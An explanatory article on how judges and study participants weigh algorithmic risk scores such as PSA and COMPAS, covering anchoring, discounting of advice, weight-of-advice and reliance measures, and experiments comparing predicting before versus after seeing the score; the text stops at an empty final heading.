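# Judges who predict before seeing algorithmic advice: anchoring, independent judgment and reliance

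## The two orders of work and how reliance is measured

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that estimates the chance that a person will be rearrested or miss a court date. Judges in the United States and several other countries receive these estimates when they set bail or pass sentence, but they don't have to follow them. Psychologists have long studied how people combine advice with their own opinion, and computer scientists now run the same kind of experiment with a machine giving the advice. One question from that work that bears directly on court procedure is whether a judge uses the estimate differently if she has already written down her own view.

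Suppose two judges assess the same man, who has pleaded guilty to burglary and has two earlier convictions. Both receive the same information, but in a different order. In the advice-first order, the judge sees the man's risk score together with the police report and criminal record before forming a view. In the prediction-first order, the judge reads the same file without the score and writes down her own estimate of the chance that police will arrest the man again within three years. This estimate is her provisional judgment. She then sees the score and may revise her estimate or keep it.

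Other papers use different names for the two orders. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, call the advice-first order the "anchoring" condition and the prediction-first order the "non-anchoring" condition. Anchoring occurs when a number seen early pulls a later estimate toward it more than the information it carries warrants, so these labels assume that seeing the advice first will have this effect. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, use "dependent" for advice-first and "independent-then-revise" for prediction-first, which describe what people do.

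### What the instruments take in and put out

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent American tool for the bail stage. According to *How the PSA Works*, a description by its publisher, APPR, the tool uses nine facts to estimate the likelihood of three outcomes, which are failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The nine facts, as listed by the think tank R Street Institute (2023), are age at arrest, whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any prior sentence to incarceration. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, and may add a flag for violence. Each jurisdiction draws up its own table linking the scores to release conditions.

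COMPAS, a commercial product whose owner discloses little about how it works, uses much more information. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on another risk tool, describes the COMPAS input as 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10 for violent and for general reoffending, and labels them low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

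Judges and parole boards consult scores of this kind when deciding bail, sentence length and early release. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS at sentencing, within limits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in judicial decisions in *Man and Machine*. They trace most of these tools to classical statistics and found one real-world use of more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

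The instruments predict somewhat better than chance. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that COMPAS was 65% accurate at predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Accuracy can mislead when few people reoffend. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5% do, a model that never predicts a new offense is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reviews that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments and, in studies of more than 500 people, 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing instruments. At 0.70, a tool ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. A judge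 would therefore make many errors by always following it, but would lose useful information by always ignoring it.

### Predicting rearrest and choosing a sentence

A risk score predicts a fact about the future. Choosing a sentence is a different task, but the two are easy to confuse because the same judge deals with both in the same hearing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference in symbols. The tool predicts an outcome *Y*, such as rearrest, from recorded facts *X*, so its prediction is *f*(*X*). The judge's own prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is information the tool lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or an irrelevant impression of the defendant's manner. The judge then makes a decision *D*, and can weigh both predictions as well as retribution and deterrence, which are not predictions about the defendant.

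How far *D* is from *Y* depends on the type of hearing. The same review describes bail courts where the law limits judges to considering the risk of flight or rearrest, so a better prediction should lead almost directly to a better decision. At sentencing, Fogliato and colleagues note, risk often matters less than the severity of the offense and restitution to victims, and it often enters indirectly, through the criminal record. Two judges can agree that the burglar has a 50% chance of rearrest and still give him different sentences. A judge can also lower her risk estimate by ten points after seeing the score without changing the sentence. So an experiment in which people revise risk estimates covers only one factor in sentencing, and we need separate evidence on how those revisions affect prison terms.

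A court could likewise ask the judge to record a provisional risk estimate, sentence, or both before seeing the algorithm's advice.

### Measuring reliance when the person has gone first

In the psychology of advice, a "judge" is anyone who receives advice and then decides. The standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, usually follows the prediction-first order. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, in which participants, typically students or laypeople, answer a set of quantitative questions, see someone else's answers, and then revise their own, all within minutes.

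The usual measure in these experiments is the weight of advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the formula as:

weight of advice = (final judgment − provisional judgment) ÷ (advice − provisional judgment)

Suppose the judge with the envelope writes 60%, sees the tool's estimate of 40%, and settles on 52.6%. She has moved 7.4 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight is (52.6 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60) = 0.37. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, 0.5 means she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the tool's estimate.

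The formula can give extreme weights for small changes when the judge's first estimate is close to the tool's. If the judge had written 42% and then moved to 45%, her weight would be (45 − 42) ÷ (40 − 42) = −1.5. To avoid this, Fogliato and colleagues drop cases in which the first estimate lies within five points of the tool's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, drops gaps below five units and also sets any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. A judge who starts at 60%, sees 40% and moves to 65% has a weight of −0.25, but after this truncation she looks the same as a judge who did not move.

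The same average weight can also result from different ways of using advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, repeat a warning from earlier work that a mean of 0.3 may come from people who move 30% of the way toward the advice every time, or from people who keep their own answer in 70% of cases and adopt the advice completely in the other 30%. These patterns affect defendants very differently, because in the second the tool alone determines the figure for some defendants and has no effect on it for the rest.

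The formula also works only if the judge's figure and the tool's are on the same scale. A judge who estimates the chance of rearrest in percent can compare it with a percentage from the tool. But COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and nobody can calculate the distance between 30 months in prison and a score of 7. If the tool recommends a sentence instead, the two figures can be compared.

Many experiments instead ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether the person will be rearrested. Someone then has to choose the cut-off that turns the tool's probability into a yes or a no. With a cut-off of 50%, the tool's estimate counts as a no, and the judge who moved from 60% to 52.6% answers yes both before and after seeing it. Her recorded answer stays the same even though her weight of advice is 0.37.

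For yes-or-no answers, the two common measures are the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the tool's, and the switch rate, the share of answers that change after the advice appears. If a judge makes predictions for 100 defendants before seeing the tool's answers, her provisional answers might match the tool's for 70 of them. After seeing the advice, she changes her answer to match the tool's in 12 of the 30 cases where they differed, and changes it to differ in 3 of the 70 where they matched. Her switch rate is 15%, and her agreement rate rises from 70% to 79%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overrate their own competence, uses a stricter "switch fraction" that counts only changes toward the system's answer and divides by the number of initial disagreements, which here gives 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. All of these figures describe the same behavior, so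 a reader comparing two studies has to check the denominator first.

The agreement rate is the weakest of these measures of reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this rate cannot separate people who followed the machine from people who had already reached the same answer. In the example, 67 of the 79 final matches existed before the judge saw the advice.

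### Good reliance and bad reliance

None of these numbers shows whether the judge should have changed the prediction. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these errors "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override".

Both definitions need only the advice, the final answer and the truth, so researchers can apply them in either order of work. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, show what gets lost when nobody records the first view. With yes-or-no answers there are eight possible histories:

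| Provisional judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Label from advice and final answer alone | What the provisional judgment reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | the error came before the advice |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | the person gave up a correct view for bad advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | the person kept an error against good advice |
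| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | the person left a correct view that the advice supported |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | the person held out against bad advice |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | the person left an error that the advice shared |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | the person dropped an error after good advice |
| right | right | right | appropriate | the advice changed nothing |

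The first two rows get the same label, but the person abandoned a correct answer only in the second. If researchers record the provisional judgment, they can compute two finer measures, which Casolin and colleagues take from earlier work. The first is how often people switched when they began wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong.

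In the example of 30 disagreements, the tool might have been right in 20 and the judge in 10. If 8 of her 12 switches were toward correct advice and 4 toward wrong advice, she switched 40% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong, and she showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. A colleague who also switched 12 times, but always toward correct advice, would have the same switch fraction and far better final answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and it treats the skill of distinguishing one case from another separately, with its own associated loss. A procedure that makes judges follow the tool less often may not change that skill.

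### Comparing the two orders

The judge who found the score printed on the file has no provisional judgment. Suppose she also writes 52.6% after reading that the tool puts the risk at 40%. If she would have said 60% on her own, her weight of advice is 0.37. If she would have said 80%, it is about 0.69, and if 55%, it is 0.16. If she would have said 52.6% anyway, the score had no effect on her estimate. Her final figure does not show which of these is true, and asking her afterwards does not help much, because she has already seen the score. Fogliato and colleagues therefore compute the measure, which they call "influence", only for the group that predicted first. The switch rate also requires an initial prediction. Judge-advisor experiments all begin with the person's own estimate, so the many weights they have produced cannot by themselves show whether the order matters.

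Comparisons between the two orders have to use the final answers, because only those exist in both. Researchers randomly assign people to one order or the other, then compare how often the final answers match the tool's, how far the final estimates are from the tool's (12.6 points in the example), or how accurate they are. Random assignment makes up for the missing provisional judgment because the two groups would have held similar views on average without the tool. If one group ends up closer to the tool, the order is therefore the likely reason. This method works only for groups and can't measure any single judge's reliance.

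How close a judge ends up to the tool's forecast doesn't measure her accuracy, since moving closer helps when the tool is right and hurts when it is wrong. Accuracy is commonly measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. If the burglar is not arrested again, the judge's revision from 60% to 52.6% improves her score from 0.36 to 0.28. If he is, the same revision worsens it from 0.16 to 0.22. It therefore takes a long run of cases to show whether an order of work makes people more accurate.

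Such a run is hard to collect in real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the "selective label" problem, in which researchers can observe new offenses only among people whom a judge released, and nobody learns what the others would have done. Experiments avoid this by using old cases with known outcomes, though the recorded outcome is usually an arrest or conviction, which misses unreported crimes. Accuracy is even harder to judge for sentences, because no later event can show that 30 months was the correct answer. An experiment can measure how far the final sentence moved toward a number, but whether that was a mistake depends on whether the number deserved any weight.

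## Why the order could matter: anchoring, attachment to one's own view and independent information

A judge who reads the score with the file and a judge who reads it afterwards end up with the same information. If both used it perfectly, they would make the same estimate, so the order can matter only because people use information imperfectly. Psychologists have two well-studied reasons to expect the order to matter. Seeing a number early can move people's later estimates toward it, so a judge who sees the score first may follow it too closely. People also hold on to opinions they have already formed, so a judge who predicts first may give the score too little weight.

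Anchoring and attachment to one's own view would both leave people who see the advice first closer to it than people who predict first. The two explanations differ on which group is making the mistake. The answer depends on how accurate the advice is and how much the judge's own view adds to it. A view formed before seeing the score usually adds more than one formed afterward.

### How an early number pulls an estimate

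Psychologists have two main explanations of anchoring. In the older one, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, a person starts from the anchor, adjusts away from it and stops too soon. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, argue that people stop early partly because they want to avoid extreme adjustments. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, they varied cues of extremeness that were plainly irrelevant to the right answer. Participants were less likely to adjust by more than a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment the task allowed. A judge who reads an estimate of 40% and thinks the file looks more like 75% might stop at 60% because a 35-point correction feels drastic.

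According to the other explanation, selective accessibility (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997), a person who considers whether a number could be right recalls mostly evidence that fits it. For example, a judge who has just read "high risk" would notice the missed court dates in the file and overlook the steady job.

The two explanations suggest different procedures. If people adjust too little, the judge should settle on a figure before she sees the tool's, so that she starts from her own. If they recall selectively, reading the file before she knows the score protects her, whether or not she writes anything down.

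Anchors also affect the sentences that legal professionals choose, but a clear test of the order of advice and judgment used photographs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the five studies by Rader and colleagues. In one, 605 people guessed a stranger's age, with a small bonus for landing within three years of it. Half saw advice before the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The advice was good because it was the median of many other people's guesses, but the researchers presented it as one other respondent's answer.

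In all five studies, Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first made fewer final guesses close to it than people who guessed first. Simple anchoring would lead us to expect the opposite. The likely reason is that someone who starts from 43 adjusts it to 40 or 46, whereas someone who guesses 42 and then sees 43 takes the match as confirmation and stays close. Participants who saw the advice first were also less confident in it and more likely to look for further cues.

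In another experiment, with 1,232 people, some participants received bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw the advice before guessing stayed too close to it, which made them less accurate. The bad advice had less influence on those who guessed first, and they were more accurate overall. Advice in either order was better than no advice.

Both results can occur when people start at the advised number and adjust away from it, which makes their estimates worse if the number was right and doesn't correct them enough if it was badly wrong. So anchoring may still be present in an experiment where the advice-first group ends up farther from the tool's estimate. In the age studies, the advice was the median of other people's guesses, so many independent guesses would fall near it, which may not be true in courts. If judges' own estimates rarely land near the tool's,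 predicting first will produce fewer of these reassuring matches. People whose first guess was far from the advice tended to ignore it.

### Why people keep their own answer

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* traces the standard experiment, in which a person answers, receives advice and answers again, to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Researchers using it have repeatedly found that people give their own view more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called egocentric discounting. This discounting is central to Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. The weight the advice deserved could be calculated in their work, and *Context of advice* notes that participants gave it less. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average weight on advice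 in such experiments at 0.2 to 0.3. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that advice lost weight as it got farther from the person's first answer.

People may favor their own first estimate over advice for several reasons. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, favor an explanation based on access to reasons. A judge knows why she wrote 60% but can't see the reasons behind the adviser's 40%, so her own figure seems better supported. People may also believe they are better at the task, or their first answer may act as an anchor. Another possible reason is commitment, the desire to stay consistent with a position one has stated. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment drove their own results, because participants answered neutral questions alone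 at a computer and earned money for accuracy, but they accept that it could be powerful when an opinion becomes public. A judge may therefore find it harder to give up a provisional estimate she announced in open court than one she wrote in a private note.

Their experiments are good evidence that having a view of one's own can make people worse at using advice. In the first, students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a shekel for every answer within 15% of the truth. The "full-view" group gave an estimate, saw five estimates that the computer had drawn at random from an earlier survey, and then answered again. The "blindfold" group saw a letter in place of each food's name and had to answer from six earlier estimates alone.

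| Study | What the full-view group did | Average error, full view | Average error, blindfold | Confidence, full view | Confidence, blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (67 people) | guessed, then saw five opinions | 76.2 | 66.0 | 56% | 47% |
| 2 (89 people) | saw the food's name and six opinions together | 76.0 | 66.1 | 56% | 48% |
| 3 (92 people) | saw the food's name and five opinions together | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 after learning the name | 58% | 44%, then 60% after learning the name |

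People who didn't know what food they were estimating were more accurate than people who did, and less confident in their estimates. In the first study, the group that knew the food kept their original answer 52.5% of the time. Advice still reduced their average error, which had been 91.2 calories before they saw it. But averaging two randomly drawn opinions gave an error of 74.1 calories and averaging six gave 55.2, so the group did about as well with six opinions as if they had averaged two.

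The second study is more useful for court procedure because its full-view group saw the food and the advice together, without being asked for a first estimate, which is the advice-first order. Their average error was 76.0 calories, almost the same as the 76.2 for people who guessed first in the first study. The comparison is rough, because the samples were separate and the number of outside opinions differed by one, but it gives no sign that writing down an estimate made people less accurate. Knowing the food seems to have been enough for people to form a private view and favor the opinions near it.

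In the third study, the blindfolded group estimated the calories from other people's opinions before learning the name of the food. They changed about 80% of their answers after that, yet their average error was still 12 calories smaller than the full-view group's. The equivalent in court would be a judge who gives an estimate based on other people's predictions, then reads the file and revises the estimate.

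The analogy is weak because these participants had five or six advisers who knew as much as they did, so their own opinion deserved only a small share of the weight. A sentencing judge has one tool and may know things about the defendant that it leaves out. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that suspending judgment may matter less when the person deciding has more expertise than the advisers.

Discounting can also be partly corrected after someone has formed a view. In experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people asked to give their final answer from another person's perspective weighted the available opinions more equally, and were more accurate, than people who answered as themselves.

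### How much weight advice deserves

Whether a weight of 0.3 is too low depends on who is more accurate. Suppose the defendant's true chance of rearrest is *T*. The judge's provisional estimate is *T* plus an error, and so is the tool's. Assume that neither errs consistently in one direction. Let s_h be the typical size of the judge's error (its standard deviation) and s_a the typical size of the error in the advice. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the expected square of her final error is:

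(1 − w)² s_h² + w² s_a² + 2w(1 − w) r s_h s_a

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives the best weight:

w = (s_h² − r s_h s_a) ÷ (s_h² + s_a² − 2 r s_h s_a)

If the judge is typically off by 20 points and the tool by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight to put on the tool's estimate is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The table compares that with the weight of 0.37 given by the judge who moved from 60% to 52.6%.

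| Judge's error | Tool's error | Correlation | Best weight on the tool | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 9.7 |

In the top row, the judge does better than the tool alone only if she gives its advice a weight between 0.6 and 1. At 0.37 she does worse than if she had copied its number. When the two are equally accurate, a weight of 0.37 reduces her accuracy very little compared with the best weight, and when the judge is more accurate, it is too high. Researchers therefore can't tell from an average weight whether people discounted the advice unless they also know how accurate each side was. In the usual experiments they often do know, and *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader,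 2022) summarizes the result as people giving advice too little weight given their own accuracy.

In the second row, the judge's errors are twice as large as the tool's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, so giving her estimate any weight makes the combined estimate less accurate. With errors of these sizes, her estimate helps only if the correlation is below 0.5. Hiding the score from her doesn't reduce the correlation to zero, because she and the tool both rely on the criminal record, and a misleading record will often cause errors in both estimates.

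Seeing the score first can further raise the correlation between the judge's errors and the score's. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) studies people who reveal their own guess when they ask for help. The newsletter of the journal that published it (OBHDP, 2024) gives the example of asking how long a project will take and adding, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The adviser's answer then shares errors with the guess, so averaging the two helps less. A judge who reads the score before the file is in the adviser's position.

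Predicting first can also make other people's advice less independent. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their view when they seek advice. A judge who has just written down a prediction of 60% might mention it to the probation officer whose opinion she wants, and that opinion would then no longer be independent of hers.

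The formula also assumes that the tool has no consistent bias. If the tool in the top row overstated every defendant's risk by 15 points, its best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.55. A judge who suspected such a bias would be right to give the tool less weight.

### When predicting first should help

The best weight gives a way to distinguish anchoring from sensible use of good advice. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out that many anchors are reasonable starting points, such as the price of the three-bedroom house next door for someone bidding on a four-bedroom house. A judge whose final estimate is close to an accurate tool's isn't necessarily biased. Strictly speaking, she is anchored only to the extent that she moves toward the early number more than its accuracy justifies. Since nobody knows a particular judge's typical error in advance, experimenters usually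 test for anchoring by making the advice wrong and checking whether people still move toward it.

The two habits can also offset each other. Suppose a judge who predicts first gives the tool a weight of 0.37, and that seeing the score first would move her own view 30% of the way toward it before she combined the two. Her total weight on the tool in the advice-first order would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.37, or about 0.56. If she is typically off by 20 points and the tool by 10, with unrelated errors, seeing the score first reduces her final error from 13.1 to 10.4. If she is typically off by 10 points and the tool by 20, it raises her final error from 9.7 to 12.0. The 30% is invented, but any moderate pull gives the same pattern.

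Predicting first should help when the tool is weak or biased, or when the judge knows something important that the tool doesn't take into account. It should hurt when the tool is much more accurate than the judge and she discounts its advice anyway. A court can't easily choose the order case by case on this basis, since it would need to know beforehand which defendants the tool gets wrong.

Predicting first has another benefit, whatever the judge does with the advice, because it records the judge's estimate separately from the algorithm's. A court or researcher could then combine the two at a weight of 0.8 and get the error of 8.9, or measure over many cases how useful the judge's views are. The hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that compares a person's judgment with a machine's, also needs the two to be separate.

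### Following too little and following in the wrong cases

With yes-or-no advice, the judge can't settle on an answer between her own and the tool's, so she has to choose in which cases to follow the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes two ways of choosing badly. It considers only cases where the person and the tool disagree, and defines the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person follows the tool.

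In the example of the judge who disagreed with the tool about 30 of 100 defendants, the tool was right about 20 of them and she was right about 10. She switched to the tool's answer in 12 cases, and was right to do so in 8. The 30 cases might include 20 with routine files, and the tool is right in 18 of these. The other 10 files contain something the tool has no input for, such as a recent disabling injury, and the judge is right in 8 of these.

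Always following the tool would give 20 correct answers out of 30. In the framework, this is the rational baseline, the higher of the scores from always following the tool and always following oneself. A perfectly rational person would follow the tool on the routine files and her own judgment on the unusual ones, and would get 26 right. This score is the rational benchmark. Combining the tool's advice with her own judgment can therefore add at most 6 correct answers.

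The real judge gets 14 right, 12 fewer than the benchmark. To explain the gap, the framework uses a hypothetical rational person who must follow the tool exactly as often as she did. That person would use all 12 switches on routine files and expect to get 19.6 right. The drop from 26 to 19.6 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too rarely. The drop from 19.6 to 14 is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by 6 gives 1.07 and 0.93, which can be compared across tasks.

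The distinction matters because the order of work might affect only one of these losses. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzed the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues and found a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss when people predicted first. Those people followed the tool at a more suitable rate, but they were no better at picking the cases in which they should follow it.

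In other experiments, choosing when to follow the AI was the larger problem. When people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, they followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing from the participants' opinions, and no order of work could have made those opinions useful. This corresponds to the row of the earlier table where the best weight is 1.

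The framework covers only the choice between two answers. A judge who moves from 60% to 52.6% has neither kept their own estimate nor adopted the algorithm's, and such cases are left to later work.

### Deciding whether to move at all

People often don't compromise between their own answer and the advice they receive, even when they can. For *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale between two options, saw advice and answered again. Half believed the advice came from an AI and half believed it came from people. Both groups saw the same advice, which the researchers had made from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants.

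They propose an activation-integration model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move (integration). They counted someone as activated if the answer moved by at least 3.5% of the scale, which happened in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the label. The label affected how often people moved, but made little difference to how far they moved once they did. People used advice labelled as AI more often for paintings, photographs of cities and estimates of income, and preferred advice labelled as human for sarcasm, which matched their beliefs about who would be better at each task.

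Himmelstein and Budescu use a similar model with three outcomes, in which a person declines the advice, adopts it completely or settles somewhere between.

These models matter for accuracy because ignoring advice in some cases leads to larger errors than using it a little every time. In the earlier example, the judge has an error of 20 and the tool has an error of 10. If she gives the tool a weight of 0.37 in every case, her typical error is 13.1. If she ignores it in 54% of cases and gives it the ideal weight of 0.8 in the rest, her average weight is again 0.37, but her typical error is 15.9. This assumes she ignores the tool at random. If she ignores it mainly when her own estimate is good, the increase in error is smaller.

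Predicting first may encourage judges to keep their initial figure, since keeping it requires no further action. A judge who hasn't yet written a figure must produce one with the advice in front of her. Vodrahalli and colleagues had everyone answer first, so their data can't be used to test this.

### Weights with AI advice in 2026

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports recent weights for advice that participants believed came from a machine. Sixty-nine people on a university course forecast figures for a fictional city, such as the number of applications for a grant, and then saw a recommendation. The researchers had set each recommendation beforehand and labelled it as coming from a particular source. On average, participants moved 0.38 of the way toward the recommendation when it was attributed to a city decision-support system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44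 for a human expert. These weights are higher than the usual 0.2 to 0.3 for human advisers. But everyone saw the sources in the same order and with different tasks, so the small gaps between the three are weak evidence of which source people trust most.

The same answers also gave weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The first set of weights averages how far each person moved toward the advice, as a share of the gap between forecast and advice. The second fits a single weight to everyone's revisions together, so cases with larger gaps count for more. If errors are unrelated and people combine estimates in the ideal way, a weight of 0.65 means they treat the adviser's typical error as about 73% of their own, while a weight of 0.38 means they treat it as about 28% larger than their own. Whether these participants seem to trust the city's system more or less than themselves therefore depends on the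 calculation.

The higher pooled weights suggest that people moved proportionally farther when the disagreement was large. That conflicts with Yaniv's finding that distant advice gets less weight. *Seeking advice* also found that people gave distant advice more weight, in experiments where they could collect as many opinions as they wanted before revising. The question is open, and it matters for courts because the order could change an outcome most when the disagreement is large.

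Unlike all of these tasks, the one in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) had no right answer, which makes it closer to sentencing a defendant. The 240 participants ranked three similarly attractive stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Both groups had recorded their own ranking before the conversation, and tailoring did not measurably change how correct or trustworthy they rated the AI. Participants who started farthest from the AI's ranking moved the most toward it, and they also rated its advice as less correct.

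## Experiments on predicting rearrest before or after seeing the risk score

The most direct evidence on the effect of predicting first comes from two experiments in which people predicted what had happened to real defendants. Both randomly assigned participants to predict either before or after seeing the tool's estimate. In Green and Chen's experiment, run in March 2019 and reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, people who predicted first made slightly better forecasts. In the experiment Fogliato and colleagues published in 2021, people who predicted first were no more accurate than those who saw the estimate at the start, and their final predictions were closer to the tool's.

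A third experiment helps with interpreting these two. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) measured how often people changed a yes-or-no answer when a machine disagreed. Everyone predicted before seeing the machine's advice, so the experiment couldn't show whether the order mattered.

The researchers recruited members of the public online, not judges, and built simple statistical tools that resemble the ones courts use. The participants are therefore a bigger reason than the tools for caution about applying the results to judges.

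| | Green and Chen | Fogliato and colleagues | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,156 for defendants, 732 for loans | 531 | 103 in the main study |
| Cases per person with the tool | 40 | 25 | 50 |
| Order | both | both | prediction-first only |
| Outcome to predict | missed court date or arrest before trial | arrest within three years | new crime within two years |
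| Participant's answer | a percentage, in steps of 10 | a percentage, in steps of 1, and a yes or no | a yes or no, with a confidence rating |
| Tool's answer | a percentage | a percentage | a yes or no |

### Accuracy in the two orders

Green and Chen used federal records of people arrested for felonies in large American counties between 1990 and 2009. They chose 300 defendants whom courts had released before trial, so they knew how each case turned out. The tool estimated risk from age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates, and had an AUC of 0.66. Participants read a short profile with the same five facts plus race and gender. They earned $2 plus up to $2 more for accurate forecasts.

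The experiment had six groups. One never saw the tool's estimate, one saw it with the profile (advice-first), and one made a forecast, saw the estimate and could then revise the forecast (prediction-first). The other three also saw the estimate with the profile. Of these, one had an answer form with the tool's number already selected, one got an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the estimate, and one learned the true outcome after each answer.

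The accuracy score was 1 minus the Brier score, so higher scores are better. A second set of participants did the same task with loan applicants, predicting who would fail to repay.

| Forecasts | Score for defendants | Score for loans |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction-first, provisional | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Advice-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Prediction-first, final | 0.782 | 0.813 |
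| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The prediction-first group beat the advice-first group by 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for loans. If the order made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about 4% and 2% of the time. Either result alone would be weak evidence, especially as Green and Chen compared several groups with the advice-first one, but the prediction-first group did better in both tasks. The effect is small. They estimate that the advice-first group would have done equally well with a tool that scored about 0.9% better.

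Participants could have matched these scores by giving every defendant the same probability. Answering 50% for everyone scores 0.75, the same as the group without the tool. About 32% of the 300 defendants missed court or were arrested again, so answering 30% for everyone would have scored about 0.78, as good as the best group. Much of what participants could gain from the tool was therefore a sense of how common these failures are, and relatively little was skill at distinguishing one defendant's risk from another's.

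In the other experiment, Fogliato and colleagues used records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were rearrested within three years. Participants first predicted, without the tool, whether each of 14 offenders would be rearrested, and learned after each prediction whether they were right. They then judged 25 more with the tool and without feedback, either making a provisional prediction before seeing the risk score or seeing the score first. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. In the prediction-first group, only final answers counted toward the bonus, but the researchers didn't tell participants this, so that they would take their provisional answers seriously too.

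The final yes-or-no answers were right 57.6% of the time in the prediction-first group and 57.4% in the advice-first group. The AUC and the rates of each kind of error did not differ significantly either. Again, both groups did slightly worse than if they had answered "no" for every offender, which would have been right 58% of the time. The tool was right about 66% of the time. It used everything the participants could read and some further details of past crimes, so the participants had little to add. A judge who has the full file and sees the defendant in court could have more to add.

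### What people learned from comparing themselves with the tool

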